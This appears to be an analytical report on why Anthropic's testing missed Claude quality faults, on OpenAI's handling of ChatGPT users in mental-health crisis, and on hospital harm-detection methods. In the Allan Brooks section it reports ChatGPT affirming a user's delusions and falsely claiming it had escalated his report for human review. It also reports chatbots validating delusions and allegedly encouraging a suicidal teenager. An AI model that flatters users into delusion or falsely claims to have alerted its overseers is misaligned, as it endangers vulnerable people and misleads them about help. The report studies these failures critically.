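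### Why tests and monitoring missed the faults

In that June incident, Anthropic posted its first notice six minutes after the errors began. In January 2026, mismatched load-balancing settings overloaded some of its servers, and Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) puts the total disruption at about two hours across two incidents. The routing error of August 2025, by contrast, lasted 30 days. Engineers can see a rise in failed requests within minutes, but misrouted requests still returned answers, so they did not raise the error rate.

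Before releasing a change widely, Anthropic normally tests it with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics, has engineers spot-check it, and tries it on a small "canary" group. These checks missed the problems users were complaining about. Anthropic said this was partly because Claude can recover from isolated mistakes, and more fundamentally because the company had relied too much on noisy evaluations.

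An evaluation score is also an average, so a rare fault barely changes it. Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 questions, and Claude answers 80% correctly on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of the questions go to the wrong servers, the expected score falls by 0.16 percentage points, while chance typically moves it by about 1.3 points. In the worst hour, the expected score would fall by 3.2 points. An engineer might well investigate a drop that large, but it would appear only if the evaluation ran in that hour and its questions were routed the same way as users' requests. Anthropic was not yet running quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

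Counting the short requests that arrived at long-context servers would have exposed this fault on the first day, more directly than harder questions and without anyone reading a conversation. Anthropic later calculated the share of requests that had been misrouted, so it presumably had the necessary records all along. It had no alarm on that number, probably because nobody had foreseen this mistake.

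### Complaints that contradicted each other

Users noticed the problem before the company's tests detected it, but their early complaints in August looked much like the usual variation in feedback. Engineers had some reason to be skeptical. Willison (2025), writing about an earlier Anthropic notice that Opus 4.1 had been degraded for 56.5 hours, found the admission notable because complaints of declining quality often turn out to be unfounded. If a company investigated every such complaint, it would mostly find bad luck or harder tasks.

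The complaints grew in late August. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* describes posts on Reddit, X and YouTube that ranged from a general sense that Claude "has gotten much worse" to detailed bug reports. Anthropic began investigating because the complaints became more frequent and persistent.

By then all three faults were active, and each produced different symptoms, on different platforms and at different rates. One person might see Thai characters, another might find the model less competent than usual, and a company using Vertex AI might see nothing wrong, and all of them could be right. An investigator looking for a single cause would have found none that fitted all the reports, so random variation would have seemed a better explanation than it was. Overlapping faults also complicate repairs, because complaints continue after one fault is fixed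 if the other two remain.

Anthropic also had no clear way to connect online complaints with its recent changes. Negative reports rose sharply on August 29, the day of the load-balancing change, but engineers did not immediately see the link because the change was routine. A Reddit post has a date and a description, but the user has no way of knowing which server produced the answer.

Anthropic's privacy and security controls limit how and when engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback. These controls protected users, but they also kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed to identify or reproduce a bug. Users who complained on Reddit without using the feedback button described a problem but did not give engineers the conversation in which it occurred.

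Complaints became more useful once engineers knew what to look for. After finding the third fault in a small model called Haiku 3.5, they recognized user reports about Opus 3 that fitted the same bug, and reversed the change there on September 12. They never reproduced the bug in Sonnet 4, despite extensive investigation, but reversed the change there too as a precaution. This was sensible because undoing the change had little downside, and engineers may never get better evidence than plausible complaints for a bug that disappears when someone switches on a debugging tool.

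### Whether the repairs worked

Anthropic replaced the approximate method of picking tokens with an exact one that is slightly less efficient, and added a test for unexpected characters. It developed evaluations that better distinguish working servers from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. It also promised tools for investigating users' reports while protecting their privacy. Anthropic wrote that even with better tests, "we also need continuous signal from users".

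The following spring showed how true that was. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), published on April 23, again traces weeks of complaints to three overlapping changes:

- On March 4 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default setting for how long the model thinks, because long thinking had made the program appear frozen for some users. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users objected, and it reversed the change on April 7.
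- On March 26 it tried to save work by clearing Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it was doing things. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
- On April 16 it added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but a broader set of evaluations, run after users complained, included one with a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

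The second change most resembles the routing error. It had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments then made the problem hard to reproduce inside the company, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. As in 2025, early complaints were hard to tell from normal variation, and neither evaluations nor internal use reproduced the problems at first. Anthropic said that users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples made the fixes possible.

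This is only a partial test of the 2025 repairs, which mostly concerned the servers that run the models. The 2026 faults were in Claude Code, the software that controls what text the model receives and how long it thinks. Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that the servers were working properly, which suggests that it had become better at ruling them out. The first change was also a deliberate trade-off that the company announced to users, not an undetected bug. But Anthropic still depended on customers to discover that its product had become worse. Fortune (2026) reported canceled subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

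Anthropic's next measures targeted this weakness more directly. It said more of its staff would use the exact version the public gets, it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and it would release changes that might reduce intelligence more gradually. It also ran its own automated reviewer on the faulty code from March. With access to the related code, the newer Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

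This time Anthropic did not publish the share of requests or users affected by any of the three faults. For the memory bug, those shares could differ as widely as they did in 2025. The bug affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour, which may be a small part of all traffic, but a programmer who kept a session open over lunch could have run into it every working day.

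## ChatGPT users in mental health crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of a mental health crisis. The percentages were tiny, but ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by then, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. That meant more than half a million people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and more than a million with signs of suicidal planning. The estimates don't show what happened to any of these people. Most of what the public knows about that comes from lawsuits, journalists and transcripts that users have shared.

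### OpenAI's estimates of October 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports the share of users and the share of messages separately. The numbers of people in this table are calculated from an assumed 800 million weekly users.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
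| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people show more than one sign, so adding up the rows would count them twice. In the suicide row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, asked clinicians to review its definitions, and used an automated system to flag conversations. A system that catches a useful share of the real cases will also raise some false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 of the users who show no signs of psychosis or mania, those errors would make up about 400,000 of the 560,000 users counted. It also misses some real cases, so the true number could be higher or lower. OpenAI warned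 that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change the results significantly.

Outsiders have had little chance to check the method. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation for the British newspaper The Observer, found that even members of OpenAI's expert council on well-being didn't know how the company had arrived at the psychosis figure. OpenAI had not disclosed how it defines or detects a delusion associated with AI. In April 2026 The Observer was still using the October estimate, which OpenAI had said "may significantly change as we learn more".

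Even an exact weekly figure would not show whether the same people are affected each week, and the two cases call for different kinds of help. If the same 560,000 people show signs of psychosis or mania every week, ChatGPT has a fairly stable group of very ill users. If they are different people each week, 29 million users a year have such an episode, or at least write something that looks like one.

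The percentages also don't show how heavily the signs are concentrated. If the average user sends 25 messages a week, the figures for psychosis and mania imply about 2 million flagged messages, or an average of three to four per flagged person. Nearly everyone flagged could have sent three or four, or 559,000 people could have sent three each while the other 1,000, the people a reviewer would most want to find, sent more than 300 each. OpenAI would have published the same percentages in both cases.

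The estimates also don't measure ChatGPT's effect on these users, and a service this large will have many users who are ill for unrelated reasons. The flagged users may include both someone the chatbot talked into a delusion and someone who was already in danger, received a good reply and phoned a friend.

### How much ChatGPT's replies improved

OpenAI published the estimates with an update to GPT-5, by then ChatGPT's default model, and said the update handled these conversations much better. It measured the improvement in three ways. Clinicians compared the new model's replies with GPT-4o's in more than 1,800 difficult cases. OpenAI estimated how often the new model and the August version of GPT-5 fell short of its guidelines in replies to real users. It also ran automated tests on more than 1,000 hard conversations for each subject. The last column of this table converts the automated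 test scores into reductions in failures, so that all three measures can be compared.

| Subject | Fewer bad replies, judged by clinicians | Fewer bad replies to real users, estimated by OpenAI | Fewer failures in automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 39% | 65% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 65% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 80% | 94% |

In every row, the clinicians found the smallest improvement. The three measures use different conversations, so their results may differ. But comparing the update with an older model should have raised the clinicians' figure. OpenAI had reported in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that GPT-5 already gave at least 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. The gap is a reason to suspect that the automated measures overstate the improvement. The clinicians' ratings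 are also inexact, since they agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies.

All these figures are relative. The October post doesn't give the share of real replies to people in crisis that were bad before or after the update, and OpenAI says the error rates in its tests, which use deliberately hard cases, are not representative of ordinary traffic. If only 1% of the people who show signs of suicidal planning received a harmful reply, 12,000 people a week would be affected.

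### Allan Brooks

OpenAI can help a user in danger only if its systems detect the conversation and someone reads it and acts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the spring of 2025, the company's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress.

That May, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential and that the fate of the world depended on him. It told him he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and urged him to warn the US National Security Agency. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the episode lasted around three weeks and took up around 300 hours. Brooks got out of it with help from another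 chatbot, Google's Gemini, but worried afterwards that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder.

Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI until January 2025, got Brooks's permission to study the transcripts, which contain more than a million words. He ran the conversation through safety classifiers that OpenAI had developed for its research with MIT and released to the public earlier in 2025. The classifiers repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages (Adler, 2025, *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*). According to Futurism, they rated more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming his "uniqueness".

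Adler ran the classifiers months after the event. His result shows that OpenAI had the means to detect the problem, but not that staff received a warning in May and ignored it. Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI had not said whether it used the classifiers on live conversations.

How useful the classifiers would have been depends on how often they flag harmless conversations. ChatGPT agrees with people a lot, so one message praising a user's originality is weak evidence of a problem. A rate of 85% over thousands of messages to one person is much stronger evidence, if few other users have rates that high. OpenAI could have checked this by calculating the rate for each user, as its researchers had done in the study by Phang and colleagues.

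Hours of use would have been an even simpler trigger for review. If Brooks's 300 hours were spread evenly over three weeks, he was talking to ChatGPT for about 14 hours a day. Some people use a chatbot that much for work, so the hours alone can't establish harm, but they would have put Brooks on a fairly short list without anyone reading his messages. In OpenAI's ordinary usage figures, the same hours would have looked like strong customer loyalty.

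Brooks also tried to report what had happened, first by telling ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally", and later that the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident". Both statements were false. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not alert staff or see whether any automatic system had flagged the conversation. False assurances like these can suppress real reports, because someone who believes the company has already received a complaint has little reason to send another. Adler mentions that a distressed user who died in April 2025 had believed ChatGPT was passing his messages on to OpenAI's executives.

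Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team to report severe psychological harm. He offered the full transcripts and warned that others might be less lucky. After some automated messages, the team explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. He replied that he was reporting psychological harm and asked for the safety or legal team. The next reply was a general explanation of why chatbots make mistakes, with a suggestion that he give bad answers a thumbs-down. He wrote a third time and attached files of excerpts, but no reply addressed them.

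Adler has some sympathy for the support team, which receives an enormous number of questions and many of whose members aren't equipped to deal with users in crisis. But recognizing this as a report of harm required no special skill. Brooks had identified the harm, explained how it happened and supplied the evidence, which is more than most classifiers could do. Using the thumbs-down button, as suggested, would have reduced his report to one negative rating among millions.

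OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress, including by encouraging breaks in long sessions.

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old American, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, about two weeks before the update that made GPT-4o so flattering. His parents are suing OpenAI and Sam Altman for wrongful death, according to AI Humanist's newsletter *I'll help you with it*, whose writer read the legal complaint. They allege that ChatGPT assisted and encouraged him over months of conversation and discouraged him from turning to his family. They also allege that OpenAI's system flagged multiple messages for self-harm and that the company did not intervene, according to Hashe's *OpenAI admits ChatGPT safeguards fail during extended conversations*.

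OpenAI disputes this account. It has expressed sympathy for the family but says the complaint quotes selectively from chats that need more context. According to the Pulitzer Center's investigation, OpenAI has also argued in court that users who came to harm, including Raine, were violating its terms of service. That argument concerns legal responsibility, not whether the company's systems recognized that Raine was in danger.

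If the allegation about the flags is correct, OpenAI's system detected the risk but nothing useful followed. OpenAI's description of its safeguards, published that August, makes this plausible. OpenAI said that a small team reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others. For users at risk of harming themselves, it described only automatic measures, such as blocking certain replies and directing people to crisis lines. A self-harm flag could therefore change what ChatGPT was allowed to say without alerting anyone to the conversation.

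OpenAI acknowledged in the same post that the automatic measures sometimes failed. Its classifiers had underestimated the severity of some content and let through replies they should have blocked. The model's safety training could also weaken in long conversations, so ChatGPT might direct someone to a crisis line at first but give a harmful answer many messages later. An average over all conversations would largely hide this failure, because most are short.

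OpenAI could have counted flags by account without a better classifier. One flagged message is weak evidence, since it may come from a song lyric or a school essay. Many flagged messages from one account over several months, as in the example from Mitchell and colleagues, are much harder to explain away. The count would have taken little computing, but someone would then have had to read the messages from the accounts with the most flags.

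### The people who read flagged chats

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) explains that automated systems flag accounts and conversations, which trained staff then assess by looking at the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time. Staff can dismiss a case, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, which may end with a report to the police.

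Many flagged conversations may not get this treatment. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to search. A former reader, whom the article calls Sarah, compared the work to reading people's diaries for a living.

A small group of reviewers would fall behind. Spending five minutes on each of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning in a week would take 100,000 hours, or 2,500 people working full time. OpenAI doesn't have to review every one of them, and most would probably not want it to. But a team of 20 could read fewer than 10,000 cases a week at that speed, less than 1% of the total, so the team's usefulness would depend almost entirely on which cases the software selects.

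Five minutes is also far too little time to read the conversations that seem to do the most damage. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 67 hours to read everything Brooks and ChatGPT wrote to each other. A reviewer who opened a single page might see a man and a chatbot enthusiastically discussing mathematics.

AI can do some of this reading. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes AI judges that go through millions of conversations, explain what went wrong in each, quote the evidence and estimate the effect on the user. They found faults that users had complained about, faults that showed only in a slight change of tone, and some that users apparently never noticed. No human team could review cases on this scale, and the judges could have followed Brooks's conversation from beginning to end. But when they report a fault that the user didn't notice, it is hard to check because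 there is no complaint to confirm it. They also have only the text to go on, and a person whose life is falling apart may write cheerfully to the chatbot throughout.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In one case, OpenAI's staff did read the conversations, months before a mass killing. Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI flagged the conversations, and about a dozen employees discussed them. Some were alarmed, and the company considered informing the Canadian police, but management decided against it. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* describes the case, based on Wall Street Journal reporting.

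On February 10, 2026, according to police, Van Rootselaar, 18, shot her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five children aged 12 and 13 at her former school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life. The province sued OpenAI and Altman in September. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report, says the main allegation is that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police, but Altman and other leaders overruled them. The province bases this allegation on whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal. Survivors are also suing, and Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports 37 claims in all.

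Few people outside OpenAI can judge whether the decision was unreasonable when managers made it, because that depends on what the conversations contained. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says the company has refused to give her government the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The answer also depends on how many other users write similar things and never hurt anyone. People describe shootings to a chatbot because they are writing a thriller, or are frightened or angry, and a company that reported all of them would send the police to many harmless people.

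Police visits to people in crisis can go badly. Nolan describes the case of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with schizoaffective disorder who came to believe that OpenAI had murdered a conscious being inside its software. In April 2025, after an altercation with Taylor, his father called the police, hoping to get him a psychiatric evaluation. Taylor died in the encounter that followed. OpenAI cites privacy as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police, but the danger of a police visit is at least as good a reason.

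These are serious arguments against reporting every alarming conversation, but they are less convincing as a defense of doing nothing further once a dozen employees have thought a case serious enough to debate. OpenAI could have asked a threat assessment specialist for an opinion, or arranged for staff to look again if the user came back.

The standard OpenAI published in August 2025 would also have made a report unlikely. It allowed reviewers to contact the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but the attack came nearly eight months after the conversations. A rule that requires an imminent threat will tend to exclude people who plan slowly, even when staff are very worried about them.

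By April 2026 OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible. It still looks for an "imminent and credible" risk, but says it allows for users who never mention a target, a method or a time. It also consults experts on mental health and behavior in difficult cases. OpenAI's description of the new process gives no figures for how many accounts the staff read, how many they refer to the police or how many referrals prove justified. Without these figures, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the new criteria identify more people who are dangerous or only produce more reports.

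### Studies of harmed users

Some researchers have begun to study cases systematically but have had few to work with. Jared Moore and colleagues at Stanford assembled a dataset of delusional spirals. Stanford HAI's *AI's delusional spirals and what to do about them* describes the pattern they found. A user presents a grandiose, paranoid or imaginary idea, and the chatbot affirms it, sometimes helps build on it, and keeps giving attention and reassurance without the resistance a friend or therapist would offer. Some participants lost relationships or careers, and one died by suicide.

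Unlike a percentage, this kind of study shows how a spiral develops. But it can't show how often spirals occur, because the researchers started with people who had been through one. To learn which of the chatbot's behaviors led to the spirals, they would also need to compare these conversations with ones that began the same way and ended harmlessly.

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab tried to make up for the shortage of cases with simulation. They generated more than 2,000 scenarios from 18 publicly reported cases in which conversations with a chatbot had worsened someone's psychosis, depression, anorexia or another condition. A co-author with a background in psychology checked a random sample for plausibility, and an AI model sorted the conversations by the kind of harm. MIT Media Lab's *The chatbot delusion crisis* reports that Pat Pataranutaporn, who led the work, sees it as a first step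 for lack of better data. The scenarios are useful for testing chatbots, but as evidence about people they still rest on 18 cases, all striking enough to have become public.

Simulated users are better suited to comparing models. Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at the City University of New York, tested five chatbots in a conversation that became steadily more delusional, and shared the results with The Observer. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro consistently validated the delusions. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were consistently safe, and became safer as the conversation grew more disturbing. This supports OpenAI's claim that its newer models are better. It also suggests that long conversations don't necessarily weaken a model's safeguards, since these two models used the added context well.

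Hospital records can miss harms from chatbots, even though clinicians see the outcome and have no stake in the product. Jim, a 51-year-old English sign-maker interviewed by The Observer, stopped sleeping and began to speak manically after weeks of talking to Grok for hours at a time. His family took him to several emergency departments, which sent him home. His family also encouraged him to use his laptop, because nothing else kept him still. In April 2025 doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act but let him keep his devices, and he went on messaging Grok from the hospital. The doctors now believe that his chatbot use brought on a psychotic episode, but it took months for anyone to make the connection.

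A search of Jim's early records for the word "chatbot" would probably have found nothing. Any count based on psychiatric notes will include only patients whose clinicians asked about chatbots and recorded the answer, so it will rise as clinicians learn to ask, even if the number of cases stays the same. It will also leave out people like Brooks, who recovered without going to a hospital.

The Human Line, a support group for people who have been through such episodes, has collected 376 self-reported psychiatric emergencies involving all the leading chatbots. The Observer separately identified at least 26 lawsuits and reported cases that allege death or serious psychiatric harm. Both numbers are very small compared with OpenAI's figure of 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis. Perhaps most of these people never reach an emergency, or perhaps few of those who do have heard of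 the group. Researchers would have to follow a random sample of flagged users to learn how much each explanation contributes. Only OpenAI could draw that sample, and it would need the users' consent.

### Changes since October 2025

OpenAI has made changes at each point where these cases went wrong. To improve detection, it added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models. In 2026 it gave ChatGPT short safety summaries, which carry relevant context between conversations. OpenAI reports that the summaries improved safe responses by 39% in its tests on suicide and self-harm and by 52% in its tests on harm to others, without making ordinary conversations noticeably worse. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could lead ChatGPT to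 treat a healthy person as suicidal in later conversations, or to overlook someone in danger.

OpenAI has also expanded human review. Since the fall of 2025, parents have been able to link their accounts to their teenage children's. If the software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parents without showing them the conversation. In April 2026 the company said adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact who would receive similar notices. Both features let OpenAI respond to signs of distress without involving the police, but they help only people who have set them up in advance.

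In October 2026, the nonprofit Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, found that protections OpenAI had promised for its teen version of ChatGPT weren't working as described, according to *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). That same month, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that the safeguards had failed to send alerts to parents. It also covered OpenAI's first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT.

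An evaluation of ChatGPT's replies would not reveal a missing alert, because a reply can be excellent even when the alert to the parents never goes out. Finding this fault requires linking two test accounts, posing as a teenager who seems to be in danger, and checking whether the alert reaches the parent's phone. OpenAI could run this test every day, since it would cost almost nothing and involve no real user's private conversations.

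## Hospitals: three ways of finding harm in the same patient records

Researchers have checked how much harm hospitals' own methods catch by reading random samples of patient records, which describe the treatment and much of what happened afterwards. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for ChatGPT users. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compares three methods on the same 795 patients from three large US hospitals. It reports 393 adverse events, which are injuries that medical care caused or contributed to. Reviewers who searched the records for clues to harm found 354 of them. Software that scanned administrative codes found 35. The hospitals' voluntary reporting systems, in which staff can describe anything that goes wrong, contained four.

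All three hospitals had outside funding for safety research, their own programs for detecting incidents, and outside recognition for their safety work. But a manager who relied on the voluntary reports would have counted one injury for every 200 patients, although about a third of patients had at least one.

### How the Global Trigger Tool works

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an independent US organization, developed the Global Trigger Tool in 2003. Earlier researchers had experts read whole records, which took too long for routine use. The tool shortens the work by telling reviewers what to look for:

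1. The hospital draws records at random from patients who have already gone home. The institute recommends 20 a month.
2. A trained reviewer, usually a nurse or pharmacist, spends up to 20 minutes on each record, checking the medications, lab results, operation notes, nursing notes and discharge summary for any of 53 triggers.
3. On finding a trigger, the reviewer looks further into the record to see whether medical care injured the patient.
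4. The reviewer grades each injury on a five-step scale that runs from temporary harm to death.
5. A physician examines the findings and makes the final decision.

A trigger is only a clue that care may have harmed the patient. One example is a dose of naloxone, which reverses the effects of opioids. The reviewer records an adverse event if a nurse gave it because the patient had received too much morphine after surgery, but not if the patient arrived in an ambulance after taking heroin. Other triggers include an order to stop a medication and a rise in creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble.

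Reviewers count any unintended physical injury from care if the injury requires extra monitoring, treatment or time in the hospital, or results in death. They don't ask whether anyone made a mistake, so known side effects and complications count too.

The hospital first picks records at random and then uses triggers only to guide the reading, so it can generalize the result to all its patients. If it instead searched every record for naloxone and read only the matches, it would find more overdoses per hour of reading but would not learn how often care harms patients overall.

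Reviewing twenty records a month is enough to measure common harm but not to find rare harm. A year's 240 records have a 95% chance of including a particular kind of injury only if it affects at least 1 patient in 80. For an injury that affects 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 2%. Even for harm that affects 20% of patients, the yearly estimate has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so a hospital could cut its rate of harm by a fifth and see no clear change.

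### What each method found

The breakdown by severity makes the tool's advantage look smaller for the worst injuries.

| Severity of the injury | Trigger-guided review | Administrative codes | Voluntary reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary, needed treatment | 204 | 23 | 0 | 227 |
| Temporary, caused or prolonged a hospital stay | 124 | 7 | 2 | 133 |
| Permanent | 8 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Needed intervention to sustain life | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
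| Contributed to death | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 354 | 35 | 4 | 393 |

More than nine in ten of the injuries were temporary. Among the 33 that were permanent, life-threatening or fatal, trigger-guided review found 26 and the codes found five, a ratio of about five to one instead of ten to one. Trigger-guided review found only four of the eight injuries that contributed to a death. Classen and colleagues conclude that neither of the other methods was better at detecting severe events. However, the two together found a larger share of the worst injuries (7 of 33) than of the temporary ones (32 of 360), so they may be better at detecting severe events, though the numbers are too small to settle the question.

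The software applied the Patient Safety Indicators, a US health agency's rules for finding complications in the codes that hospitals assign when a patient leaves. Hospitals already have these codes, so the method costs little and makes it easy to compare hospitals. Of the three methods, it is the closest to a company's dashboard and has the same main weakness. It can count only what somebody has already categorized. Adding categories helps a good deal. At one of the hospitals, the indicators identified 5.8% of the harmed patients, while a rival system that uses many more codes identified 46.6%, although it also wrongly flagged about 10% of the unharmed patients.

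Voluntary reporting did worst. Sharek (2012), a pediatrician who reviewed these methods in *The Emergence of the Trigger Tool as the Premier Measurement Strategy for Patient Safety*, says such reports identify between 2% and 8% of adverse events. He attributes this to the time it takes to fill in a report, many staff members' expectation that reporting will lead to punishment, and the fact that physicians report much less often than nurses.

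A hospital can receive many reports that cover few of its injuries. Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues (2014) used the Global Trigger Tool on 960 random records from four years at a Swedish university hospital and found 271 adverse events. When they searched the hospital's reporting system for each event, they found 17, or 6.3%. Staff filed 24,834 reports over the same period, and the record review implies about 36,000 adverse events across all 128,100 comparable admissions. Comparing those totals would suggest that staff reported about two-thirds of adverse events, which is far too high because many of the reports must have been about risks, near misses and suggestions for improvement, which the system also accepted. The paper, *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital*, recommends using reports to spot risks and near misses, and record review to find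 injuries.

### The objection to the 90% figure

Classen and colleagues report that the tool detected 90% of all adverse events, or 354 of 393. But the 393 include only events that at least one of the three methods found. If all three missed another 200, the tool's share would fall to 60%. Sharek describes the 393 as events that expert chart review had detected, which would make the 90% a proper test, but the original article describes them as the combined total of the three methods.

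The counts for the three methods add up to exactly 393, so no event was counted under more than one method. But if the tool caught nine in ten events of every kind, it should have caught about 31 of the 35 that the codes revealed. Either the researchers credited each event to only one method, or the codes picked up injuries that reviewers using the tool tended to miss. In the second case, there may be many more injuries that neither method would find.

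The researchers ran a better test at one of the three hospitals, where a separate team led by physicians read the same patients' complete records, including earlier and later medical history and financial records. Measured against this review, the tool identified 94.9% of the patients who had suffered at least one adverse event, and voluntary reports identified none. This is good evidence that the tool misses little of what a thorough reader would find. But the comparison can't show how many injuries nobody wrote down, and researchers who watch care as it happens consistently find more harm than those who read records afterwards.

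The Institute for Healthcare Improvement helped pay for the study, and every author had some affiliation with the institute, which is another reason for caution. The study's broad definition of harm also raises its total, which was 33% of admissions. Earlier US studies that counted only more serious injuries found adverse events in around 3% or 4% of admissions.

None of this makes the other two methods look much better. The ratio between 354, 35 and 4 doesn't depend on how many further events there were. It would be misleading only if many of the 354 weren't real injuries, but a physician had confirmed each one.

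### How often a trigger leads to real harm

Many triggers are false alarms, which the physician's check removes. *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients*, a systematic review by Gutiérrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson (2025), covers 100 studies from 37 countries. In the studies that reported a positive predictive value for the Global Trigger Tool, the average was 54.5%, so a little over half of the patients with a trigger in their record had suffered an adverse event. On average, the tool flagged 86.6% of harmed patients and did not flag 68.2% of unharmed patients.

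These averages are weakly supported because only 34 of the 100 studies reported any predictive value, including 10 of the 75 that used the Global Trigger Tool. An earlier systematic review of eight studies found that the tool had a positive predictive value of 30.4%. Values for individual triggers ranged from 0% to 100%, so a hospital that adopts the whole list will probably spend some time checking triggers that are useless for its patients.

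Triggers do well in hospitals largely because harm is so common there. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients have been harmed. At the average accuracy that Gutiérrez-Mendoza and colleagues report, triggers would flag about 260 of them and 223 of the other 700, so more than half of the flags would be right. If the same triggers were used to find a harm that affects 1 person in 1,000, fewer than 3 in every 1,000 flags would be right. A chatbot company that uses a classifier's flags as triggers is usually looking for rare harms, so it would need far more accurate triggers than hospitals use.

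### Why hospital staff did not record harm

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) reviewed a random sample of 770 patients who left the hospital in October 2018 and were covered by Medicare, the US government's health insurance, mainly for older people. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* reports that 25% of the patients had been harmed and that better care could have prevented 43% of the injuries. For a follow-up published in 2025, HHS OIG asked the hospitals whether they had known about each injury.

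Hospitals' reporting and surveillance systems missed about half of the patient injuries examined in HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives the figures. Hospitals supplied information on 266 injuries. Their systems had missed 49% of these, and HHS OIG couldn't tell whether they had captured another 16%. That leaves 94 injuries, or 35%, that the hospitals had definitely captured. They were no more likely to have captured severe injuries than temporary ones, so the injuries these systems miss are not only minor ones.

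In 2012, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* found that staff had failed to report 86% of events, a much worse figure than the new report's. But the earlier report counted only what staff entered in incident reporting systems, while the new one also counts other kinds of surveillance. Hospitals had most often captured the 94 injuries through record reviews (54%) or by monitoring patients in real time (40%). Much of the apparent progress could therefore come from counting more sources, and HHS OIG says only that hospitals "may have improved".

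According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, staff did not count 46% of the missed injuries as harm because they considered them known complications or side effects. They said another 20% were hard to distinguish from the patient's illness. About one in six did not meet the hospital's criteria for recording, and several hospitals required staff to record only serious injuries and deaths. Only 8% were injuries that staff conceded they should have recorded.

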